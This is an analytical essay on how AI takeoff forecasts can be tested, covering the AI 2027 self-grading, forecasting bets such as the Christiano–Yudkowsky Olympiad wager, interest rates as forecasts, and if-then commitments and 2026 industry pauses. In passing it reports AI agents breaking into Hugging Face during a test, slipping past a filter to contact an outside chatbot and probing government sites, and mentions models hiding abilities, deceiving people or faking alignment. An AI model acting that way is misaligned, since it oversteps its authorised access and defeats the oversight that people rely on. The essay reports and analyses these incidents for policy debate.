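Automating half the work only doubles the speed. To reach the factors of 5 and 25 in the AI 2027 team's takeoff forecast, AI would have to do 80% and then 96% of the work. These percentages are approximate, since AI could also save work by choosing better experiments. The CRUX result suggests that the remaining human share includes judgement about which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. If agents can't acquire that judgement, the speed-up should level off.

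*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments. But P-Zero's tasks had checkable answers, unlike those used by Kirgis and colleagues. Testing the same model on both kinds of task would show whether its skill extends to tasks without checkable answers.

METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. AI 2027 depicted a similar speed-up for the end of 2026, with AI making research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast. The match is impressive for a scenario written in April 2025, but METR measured the speed-up by benchmark scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

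We would also see roughly a doubling if AI had taken over half the work and then stopped improving at the other half. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without ever more people and computers. AI 2027 implies that the factor should keep rising towards 5 and then 25, but if the bottleneck account is right, it should stay near 2 until people find a way around the next obstacle. The next measurement will therefore be better evidence about the causal dispute than the first.

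### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if investment in computers and staff also slowed.

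The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench but slightly underestimated revenue. It predicted that the best score on a version of the benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would be $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Other forecasters made similar mistakes in a survey that, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'". They expected higher SWE-bench scores than models achieved but only about half the actual revenue.

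Someone who thinks benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness might have expected the reverse, with scores running ahead of sales. The revenue figures are therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though customers may pay for a product before they know how much it helps them.

The headline figure depends on how the team combines the predictions. Averaging all fifteen gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged over categories instead. In August it raised its estimate to 70 to 90%. By then it had also dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and begun estimating uplift separately for public and unreleased models, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up.

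Uplift was well behind schedule in both gradings. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published its first trial when the scenario came out. The explanation is reasonable, and the team still counted the miss. The team was also wrong about how much attention the public would pay to AI, which it calls its biggest error. It now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey question, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. It may well have, but teams are more likely to look for a better measure after a prediction fails than after one succeeds, and they can almost always find one.

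More fundamentally, the grades compare AI 2027 only with events, not with a rival forecast. A simple extrapolation of existing trends might have scored just as well on revenue and computing power, without assuming that AI speeds up its own development. To find out whether that assumption made AI 2027 more accurate, a grader would have to score a trend line on the same questions, and ideally Narayanan and Kapoor's own numbers too.

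### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Narayanan has named several results that would change his views. In April 2025 he discussed the pace of AI with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and expects much faster progress than he does. In the published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they consider what he should conclude if 2025 or 2026 brought a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he wanted to use it. Narayanan replied that this "would definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation.

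He also told Cotra that an agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding would be very convincing, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. An AI that learned a real-world skill almost entirely in the laboratory would be very convincing too. He would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams and spend significant sums of money.

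These commitments are unusually clear for a public debate, but people could still disagree about whether events had met them, because neither Cotra nor Narayanan said how often the assistant would have to succeed or who would decide. Narayanan had apparently not made the big shift by August 2026, when the CRUX paper he co-wrote still described members of its core team as known for doubting that a runaway was imminent.

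If no such assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026, that tells us little. The AI 2027 forecasters had agreed in the joint essay that AI might still be unable to book a flight in 2029, so they too gave failure in 2026 a substantial probability. Promising to update if AI succeeds at a task makes a good test only if the other side thought success considerably more likely.

In their conversation, Narayanan explains what would make him expect faster change, but Cotra doesn't name a result that would make her expect slower change. A run of failures by AI systems can't settle the dispute if she hasn't said what would count against her forecast.

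Narayanan doubts that narrow yes-or-no questions can capture a disagreement between worldviews. He would prefer to collect many indicators and have people judge which worldview fits them better. The result would then not depend on one flight booking, but each side could more easily favour the indicators that suit it. The two camps could reduce this problem by choosing the indicators and judges beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another forecast of AGI by 2027, similarly lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

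### Progress hidden inside companies

Outsiders may not know that an AI system has succeeded at a task if the company that built the system has not released it. In AI 2027, the leading company could stay ahead of its rivals by selling products only slightly better than theirs while keeping its best models for its own research. A test of public models would then show slow progress even while the fast forecast was coming true.

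This already limits the CRUX study. Anthropic had restricted the ability of its stronger model, Fable 5, to do advanced AI research, so the researchers used Opus 4.8. Their result may therefore not apply to the agents Anthropic uses internally.

In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report Cotra's suggestions for making internal progress visible. Companies could publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they had a product to launch. They could also run randomised trials on their own staff and disclose how much decision-making they have handed over to AI. Cotra is more interested in the share of a company's code that AI both writes and reviews than in the share it writes, because a person who has to approve every change is still a bottleneck.

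Companies may refuse to reveal figures that would help their competitors. They could report to an independent body that published only an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that readers could probably guess each company's figures. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, but Cotra doubts that a small agency could understand it quickly enough or convince the public. She would prefer companies to publish the data so that researchers could argue openly about what it means. Narayanan also supports making companies reveal how they use AI internally, and considers this a much smaller restriction on their freedom than a ban on open models.

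## Using bets and investments to test forecasts

Bets make it harder for forecasters to deny later what they meant by words like "likely", because the odds they accept limit the probabilities they could have had in mind. *A bet for Samo Burja* is a public offer to an analyst who had said he would bet against AGI in the next five years. The writer would pay Burja $1,000 if AGI didn't arrive by then and win $100 if it did, so the writer would break even at a 91% chance of AGI (1,000 / 1,100). Burja should accept if he thinks the chance is any lower than that, so accepting would reveal very little about his forecast.

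Two people can bet on an event whenever they give it different probabilities. If one says 8% and the other 16%, they can trade a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. At a price of 12 cents, each expects to gain four cents. If both say 12%, no price gives both an expected gain. If two people search for a long time and find no bet, this suggests that their forecasts agree on everything that can be settled in time. The 2025 workshop suggested this about its two camps.

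However, people might have other reasons not to bet. They may be unable to agree on terms, one of them may decline to give numbers, or the stake may be too small to matter. Fortune (2022) reported on a $500,000 bet over Elon Musk's claim that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, but that sum would hardly affect someone as rich as Musk.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

The best-known search for a bet about AI was in late 2021, between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone. Scott Alexander summarises their dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano predicted that world output, then doubling about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse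 version of an invention before they build the good one. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before AI that is excellent at it, and would already speed up growth. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly ended the world. He thought regulators would keep useful AI out of most industries for years, but couldn't stop a superintelligence. He also thought an AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Above all, he argued that small improvements in a design can have large effects. For example, chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if each produces 1.001.

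Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will take any easy improvement they find.

Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and suggested benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, investment, and how often trends would break. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, since both of them would predict the near future by extending the same straight trend lines. Christiano admitted that they might make exactly the same predictions until someone developed AGI, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky could not keep citing ordinary events as evidence for his own view.

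Yudkowsky said that people like Christiano were repeatedly surprised by AI progress, which seems to imply that his forecasts differed from theirs.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who understood physics could have predicted that people would send a probe to the Moon without knowing when, or what rockets would look like five years later. Yudkowsky was also willing to bet against a large set of Christiano's confident predictions, because he expected progress to be less regular than Christiano did. Critics reply that outsiders cannot check a theory that makes no near-term predictions of its own. Both points are reasonable. The theory may be true, but people who doubt it cannot be expected to change their minds before the end point arrives.

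Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet about growth when they discussed the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove it before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought growth was unlikely to reach that rate before the world ended, but he also wasn't sure that a machine would prove the hypothesis by then. A bet on the proof would not have tested their disagreement about the economy.

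### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano at first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and the scores needed for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano's research had therefore halved the ratio between their forecasts, but it concerned the contest rather than takeoff.

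In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed to score his bet with Yudkowsky, which involved no money, in "bits". Each bit doubles the odds in favour of the person who earns it. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it would earn Yudkowsky one bit. Failure had a 92% chance on Christiano's forecast and an 84% chance on Yudkowsky's, a ratio of only 1.1, so it would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. An observer who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would put 67% on Yudkowsky's after a gold medal, or 52% on Christiano's after four years without one.

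Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. If he gave gold an 8% chance and a fast takeoff a 50% chance after gold, his probability of a fast takeoff without gold had to be (0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92, or about 28%. The more likely outcome, no gold, should therefore have lowered his probability of a fast takeoff by only about 2 percentage points.

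In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad. The software developer Simon Willison noted that both scored 35 points out of 42 and failed on the last problem, which only six of the 630 human contestants solved completely. The terms were somewhat unclear, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he preferred the stricter wording, which required the AI to exist before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

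Yudkowsky had won the bet, but the result settled little about takeoff. Christiano had written beforehand that it would be weak evidence about whether trends in AI continue, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. He added that it wouldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in this one. He had also said he would change his views less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

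The contest was not a very good measure of ability either. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A year with more problems of intermediate difficulty would have been more informative. But Epoch AI was asking what the contest added to what people knew in mid-2025. An AI that could write five complete proofs would have greatly surprised people in 2021, but by the time of the contest they had already seen most of that progress happen gradually.

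Many people outside the debate had been more optimistic than either man. One trader considered it a bargain to bet the price of "yes" on the prediction market down from 58% to 40%. Yudkowsky's victory may therefore show only that he was less wrong about mathematics contests, which doesn't make him right about the end of the world. In 2025, one reader of the thread said he had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

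*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet, for money, with Michael Vassar. Vassar asked how winning such bets could get people to update their beliefs. Christiano's list of planned updates is one answer. It would have worked better if Yudkowsky had written one too, and if they had found ten such questions. Ten independent results, each twice as likely under one forecast as under the other, would multiply the odds in favor of the first forecast by about a thousand.

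### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* challenged a claim that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It listed milestones including an IMO gold medal, a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark, a training run on hardware worth a billion dollars, and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher. Under the terms quoted in the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu would win an even-odds bet if no more than one milestone had been reached by 1 January 2026.

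Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both long before the deadline. Barnett had not yet lost when he conceded, but he thought he almost certainly would, and that any win would be on a technicality.

The concessions show that both men had underestimated how fast AI would reach the milestones. They don't show that the original claim was right, because someone can expect AI to pass difficult tests quickly without expecting it to become extremely dangerous. The two camps of 2025 both expect high scores, so the same bet could not show which camp is right. A loser can also pay a bet without accepting the winner's explanation of the result. After an early jump in scores on MATH, one of the losers said that the benchmark had turned out to be surprisingly easy, not that language models had turned out to be surprisingly good at mathematics.

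### Betting on catastrophe or great wealth

People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to bet on it, since they could never collect. People who expect AGI to make everyone richer may also refuse to bet that it will arrive. Suppose a believer expects AGI to make everyone five times richer, and a dollar is worth a fifth as much to someone with five times the wealth. If she bets a dollar at even odds, the dollar she could win is worth only a fifth as much to her as the dollar she could lose. If p is the chance of AGI, she should accept only if p × 0.2 is greater than 1 − p, which requires p to be above 83%. A believer who sincerely gives AGI a 70% chance can therefore still refuse the bet.

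Christiano ran into the same problem when he tried to bet on growth. In the *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thread, he gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could win early only if the world looked so close to ending that there was no time left for four such years. Christiano called it unsatisfying that the bet might not pay out until right before the world ended.

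One way round this is for the doubter to pay first, so that the believer can use the money while it still has value. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the believer pays back a larger sum. Greg Colbourn, who feared that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027, made a €10,000 bet of this type.

Suppose the doubter pays 10,000 now and the believer must pay back 20,000, adjusted for inflation, after three years. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, r the yearly return on money after inflation, n the number of years, and R the repayment divided by the original payment. The bet breaks even when the expected repayment equals what the money would otherwise have earned:

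(1 − p) × R = (1 + r)^n

With R = 2, n = 3 and r = 5%, p is 1 − 1.158 / 2, or 42%. Someone who puts the risk above 42% should take the money, and someone who puts it lower should pay it. Ignoring interest would put the dividing line at 50%.

Now suppose the doubter thinks the believer has a one in five chance of being unable or unwilling to repay. The expected repayment falls by a fifth, and the doubter should pay only if they put the risk of the world ending below 28%. So a doubter who says 35% and a believer who says 60% can't bet on these terms, even though they disagree widely. A larger repayment would help only if it didn't make default more likely. The believer could lock up assets as security, but people who think the world is ending usually want to spend those assets.

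An up-front bet is also a loan, so the believer may accept it just to borrow money. Daniel Kokotajlo once accepted $1,000 from a doubter and agreed to pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. If such a bet ran for seven years, the real interest rate would be about 1.4% a year. Plenty of people who don't expect AGI at all would take that loan, so we can infer almost nothing about Kokotajlo's timeline from his acceptance. The doubter's acceptance is better evidence of his beliefs, since he gave up other uses of the money for a small return that he would lose if AGI arrived. The two also had to name an arbiter, because no short definition of AGI could cover every case.

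### Interest rates as a public forecast

Anyone who lends money for thirty years is making an up-front bet with the rest of the world. If lenders expect to be dead or very rich by the time they are repaid, they should demand a high interest rate. A lender who is indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year satisfies

(1 + r) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ) = 1

Here r is the real interest rate and δ is the chance of a catastrophe during the year. The lender's spending grows at the rate g, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as she gets richer. Her impatience is ρ. When all the rates are small, this is roughly

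r = ρ + γg + δ

With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but the annual chance of extinction is 8%, the rate is also 11%. A high rate could therefore mean that lenders expect either rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. Bonds have an advantage over public bets because large investors can make money by correcting a price they think is wrong.

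The method is less sensitive than it looks. Suppose growth in a fast scenario stays at 2% for five years and is then 10% for twenty-five. If investors were sure of this, the thirty-year rate would be about 9.7%. If they are unsure, they should average the present value of a future repayment across the scenarios, weighted by probability. A dollar repaid after thirty years is worth about 41 cents today in the slow scenario and 5.5 cents in the fast one. With a 20% chance of the fast scenario, it is worth 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 5.5, or about 34 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 3.6%.

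| Chance of the fast scenario | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.7% |

Raising the probability of a transformation from zero to 20% adds only 0.6 percentage points to the interest rate, because the bond pays off mainly in the slow scenario, where people still need the money. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't certain of a transformation, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance.

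Expecting transformative AI might also make people save more. A worker who expects to lose her job to AI in 2030 has a reason to save now, and so does anyone who thinks the owners of capital will receive most of the gains. If enough people save more for these reasons, interest rates could fall.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stay lower for weeks. The simple formula implies that investors had become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. We would not expect this if each release had persuaded them that a fast takeoff was near. However, the sample contains few releases, and other economic news can affect yields in the same weeks.

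Share prices are even harder to interpret. Someone who bet against Nvidia or Google shares because they doubted that AGI was near could be right about AGI and still lose money, since those companies might make large profits from ordinary AI products.

### Careers and savings as evidence

A person's actions may be more convincing than a small bet. The writer who challenged Burja had left a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety, and described the lost income as "a bet against the universe". That income was probably far more than $1,000.

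It is still hard to infer a probability from a career change. Someone might change career because of a 10% risk of catastrophe, if she cares enough about preventing it, or because she finds the new work more interesting. Savings are also hard to interpret. During the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned that he had a retirement account worth $6,000, although he thought the world might well end before he retired. People have reasons to keep some savings even if they probably won't need them, and we can't tell from a single account whether someone is saving less than they otherwise would.

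Following the same people over time would give better evidence. If someone's median forecast for AGI moved from 2045 to 2030 and she then stopped paying into her pension, while similar people whose forecasts hadn't changed kept paying, the new forecast would be a plausible cause. We would learn what she believed, but still wouldn't know whether her forecast was right.

### What the companies' investment shows

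AI companies are spending heavily on data centres in 2026. Both camps expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and that alone could justify a great deal of investment, so the spending need not be a bet on the AI 2027 forecast.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and earns 25 a year, after running costs, for the five years its chips are useful. The total of 125 may be a good enough return without any takeoff. A company that also gives superintelligence a 20% chance has an extra reason to build, but outsiders can't tell from the data centre alone whether the company holds that view. Companies may also invest because they fear losing customers to a rival. And if the chips are obsolete by 2031, buying them is little evidence of what the company expects in the 2030s, when the two forecasts differ most.

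Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differed somewhat more on investment. Christiano expected enormous sums to flow into AI well before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky thought regulation might prevent this by keeping AI products off the market. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that if companies began to invest more than $50 billion in a single model, the world would look at least a little more like the one Christiano described. Such spending was possible under Yudkowsky's forecast but more likely under Christiano's. The growth in spending since then is therefore weak evidence for Christiano, just as the gold medal was for Yudkowsky.

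To distinguish the camps of 2025, we would need to see companies make choices that would be profitable only if one forecast were right. A company that expected superintelligence by 2030 might borrow for thirty years at an interest rate it could not afford with ordinary growth, or turn away paying customers to use nearly all its chips for its own research. A company that expected decades of gradual adoption would have more reason to train its customers' staff and adapt its products to each industry. Even from these choices, we would learn only what the companies' managers believed, and they might be wrong.

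## Planning before the disagreement is settled

People with different AI forecasts can still agree on a plan. They choose a *trigger*, an observation that will prompt a review or an action, and decide beforehand what to do if it occurs. In the same way, two villagers who disagree about whether the river will flood this year can agree to leave if the water reaches a certain mark.

In AI policy, such a plan is usually called an *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing the model or stop developing it further if the safeguards aren't ready.

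Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the AI would give this person a substantial chance of success (more than 10%, for instance), the developer may offer it only in a form that reliably keeps the advice from determined users. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do these things should not even keep the model.

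Karnofsky thinks both sides might accept this. People who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later, or never, think they are agreeing to little more than some tests.

### Which disagreements a trigger can bridge

The compromise works when the two sides disagree about how likely the trigger is but agree about what it would mean. Alice and Bob, in the earlier example, disagreed about whether AI would transform economic growth by 2030 but agreed about how dangerous that would be, so they could agree today on what to do if it happened. Blake and Yael could not base a plan on METR finding that AI can evade shutdown, because that finding would push their estimates of the risk further apart. They would still disagree about any precaution with an action threshold between those estimates.

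For the plan to work, people also have to see the trigger before the harm occurs, and both sides have to accept it as evidence when it comes. The response has to take effect faster than the danger grows. Preparing it has to use few resources, since one side expects the preparations to be wasted.

The two camps of 2025 agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology. But they would need an earlier sign to act on, because by the time everyone accepted that strong AGI existed, it might be too late to prepare. In their joint Asterisk essay, they said they were still working together on metrics that could show which of the two futures was coming.

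Earlier signs are often harder to interpret. The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would be to let novices try to make and release a weapon with the AI's help, but nobody can run that test. Researchers can give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive, so most just ask the AI questions about chemistry and biology. An AI that answers badly is probably not dangerous, but one that answers well may be dangerous or may have memorised the answers. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof.

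### When the warning is shorter than the response

Suppose a government needs 12 months to respond to a dangerous AI capability, because it has to pass a law, hire inspectors and install monitoring equipment. The trigger gives 36 months' warning if takeoff is slow and 6 months' if it is fast.

| Plan | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the trigger | Ready 24 months early | Ready 6 months late |
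| Do half the work now | Ready 30 months early | Ready just in time |

Two forecasters might both support the first plan, but it works only if takeoff is slow. Suppose being late causes a loss of 100, and one forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 2% chance while the other gives it 40%. If the government waits for the trigger, they expect losses of 2 and 40. If doing half the work now costs 1, both should want to do it. If it costs 4, only the second should. They then disagree about what to build now because they disagree about takeoff, although they still agree on what to do if the trigger occurs.

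The government could also choose an earlier trigger, but a buffer that seems generous today may be too short in a fast takeoff. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once used a sixfold buffer in "effective compute". This measure counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that buffer would last about nine months. If AI then made progress five times as fast, it would last less than two months. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

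*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends that governments sign if-then commitments that take effect when an AI system shows a forbidden capability. One objection is that countries would "race to the brink" and then hope they could stop. Each country would also have to verify that the others had stopped, so they would need to install monitoring before anyone reached that capability. A country that thinks the capability is decades away may not want to pay for monitoring now.

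### Automatic responses and new decisions

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They want these triggers to prompt a reassessment, and they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute a threshold's significance when AI reaches it, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

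*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* starts from similar facts but draws the opposite conclusion. It describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if an AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. AI models have since done these things, or nearly done them, so the paper argues that companies should now pause as though they had made the promise.

But a promise made in 2020 could have set the threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards for an AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers more tests and faster preparation. If Anthropic was right, an automatic response would have been a mistake. But a company might also claim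 that a threshold was wrong because the safeguards had become inconvenient.

This suspicion is the best reason for a firm commitment. A company has the most to lose from stopping just when it has to decide whether to stop, and an earlier promise gives it a reason to stop anyway. Outsiders can also tell when it has broken a firm promise, whereas a promise to reassess is almost impossible to break.

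One compromise is to make a small first step automatic and decide the rest at the time. For example, a company could promise to stop training for thirty days after a trigger and then publish its reasons for resuming. A false alarm would delay training by a month, and the people who wanted to continue would have to make their case publicly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote contained an exception, though many people thought the promise was unconditional. At first the exception applied only to an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a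 competitor was about to reach one of the capability levels without equivalent protection.

The first major trigger worked fairly well. To meet the standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic (2026) says it introduced the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

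Higher thresholds were more difficult. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The safeguards were also becoming harder to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

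These difficulties gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A company that expects such a declaration to create months of work will look harder for reasons to doubt the evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. Under the new version, it will delay developing a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one but can't show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe but it can't do the same. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

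Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change to Anthropic's policy as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but he admits it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

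Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but they came to prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. That seems right, but the new conditions mean that a company in a close race may never have to pause. If every company waited for its competitors to prove their models safe, none would have to do so first.

The revised policy still contains a threshold for AI research, which is reached when a model could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle whether the threshold has been reached. METR used a later baseline, the period just before October 2025, attributed part of the speed-up to other causes, and gave a wide range for the speed-up in benchmark scores. People could therefore use the same finding to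 support whichever conclusion they wanted, citing the best guess to argue that the threshold has been reached, or the baseline or the lower end of the range to argue that it hasn't.

### What prompted the restrictions and pauses of 2026

OpenAI's policy also has preset risk levels, the highest being "Critical". In the version Karnofsky described, OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if its risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. The company therefore had to judge how well its safeguards worked to know whether it had to stop.

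On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber-attacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

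The preset level seems to have influenced these restrictions, and OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Karnofsky recommends. But the broader training pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September another agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools. (The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.)

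Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. He wanted better security and alignment before training began, and had moved dozens of engineers off improving the models' abilities and onto work such as security and monitoring. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

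| Action | What prompted it | Preset trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, May 2025 | A capability threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI's limits on internal work, August 2026 | Possible Critical level | Mostly |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's restricted release, September 2026 | Critical level | Partly |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | Agents acting outside their limits | Apparently not |
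| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Concern about security and alignment | Apparently not |

In these six cases, preset capability levels led companies to add safeguards and limit access, but companies stopped training because of decisions they made at the time. Six cases are too few to show that preset levels can't cause a pause, and outsiders don't know what the companies discussed privately.

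Incidents have an advantage as triggers because it is harder to dispute whether an agent broke into another company than whether a model has passed a threshold. A company could promise in advance to stop a type of training after any such incident. However, the trigger comes only after some harm has occurred. This may be acceptable if the first incidents are small, but someone who expects a fast takeoff has less reason to assume they will be.

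### The calls to pace AI development

Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace of AI development in a letter in July 2026, and Amodei made a similar appeal in an essay on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he restates the essay's three steps: companies should give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and industry should jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

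Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of the rivals who supported Amodei, also agreed to admit outside evaluators. President Trump opposed a slowdown, but Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and the leading AI companies, recommended measures similar to the first step. People can therefore support outside evaluators even if they don't think AI is moving too fast.

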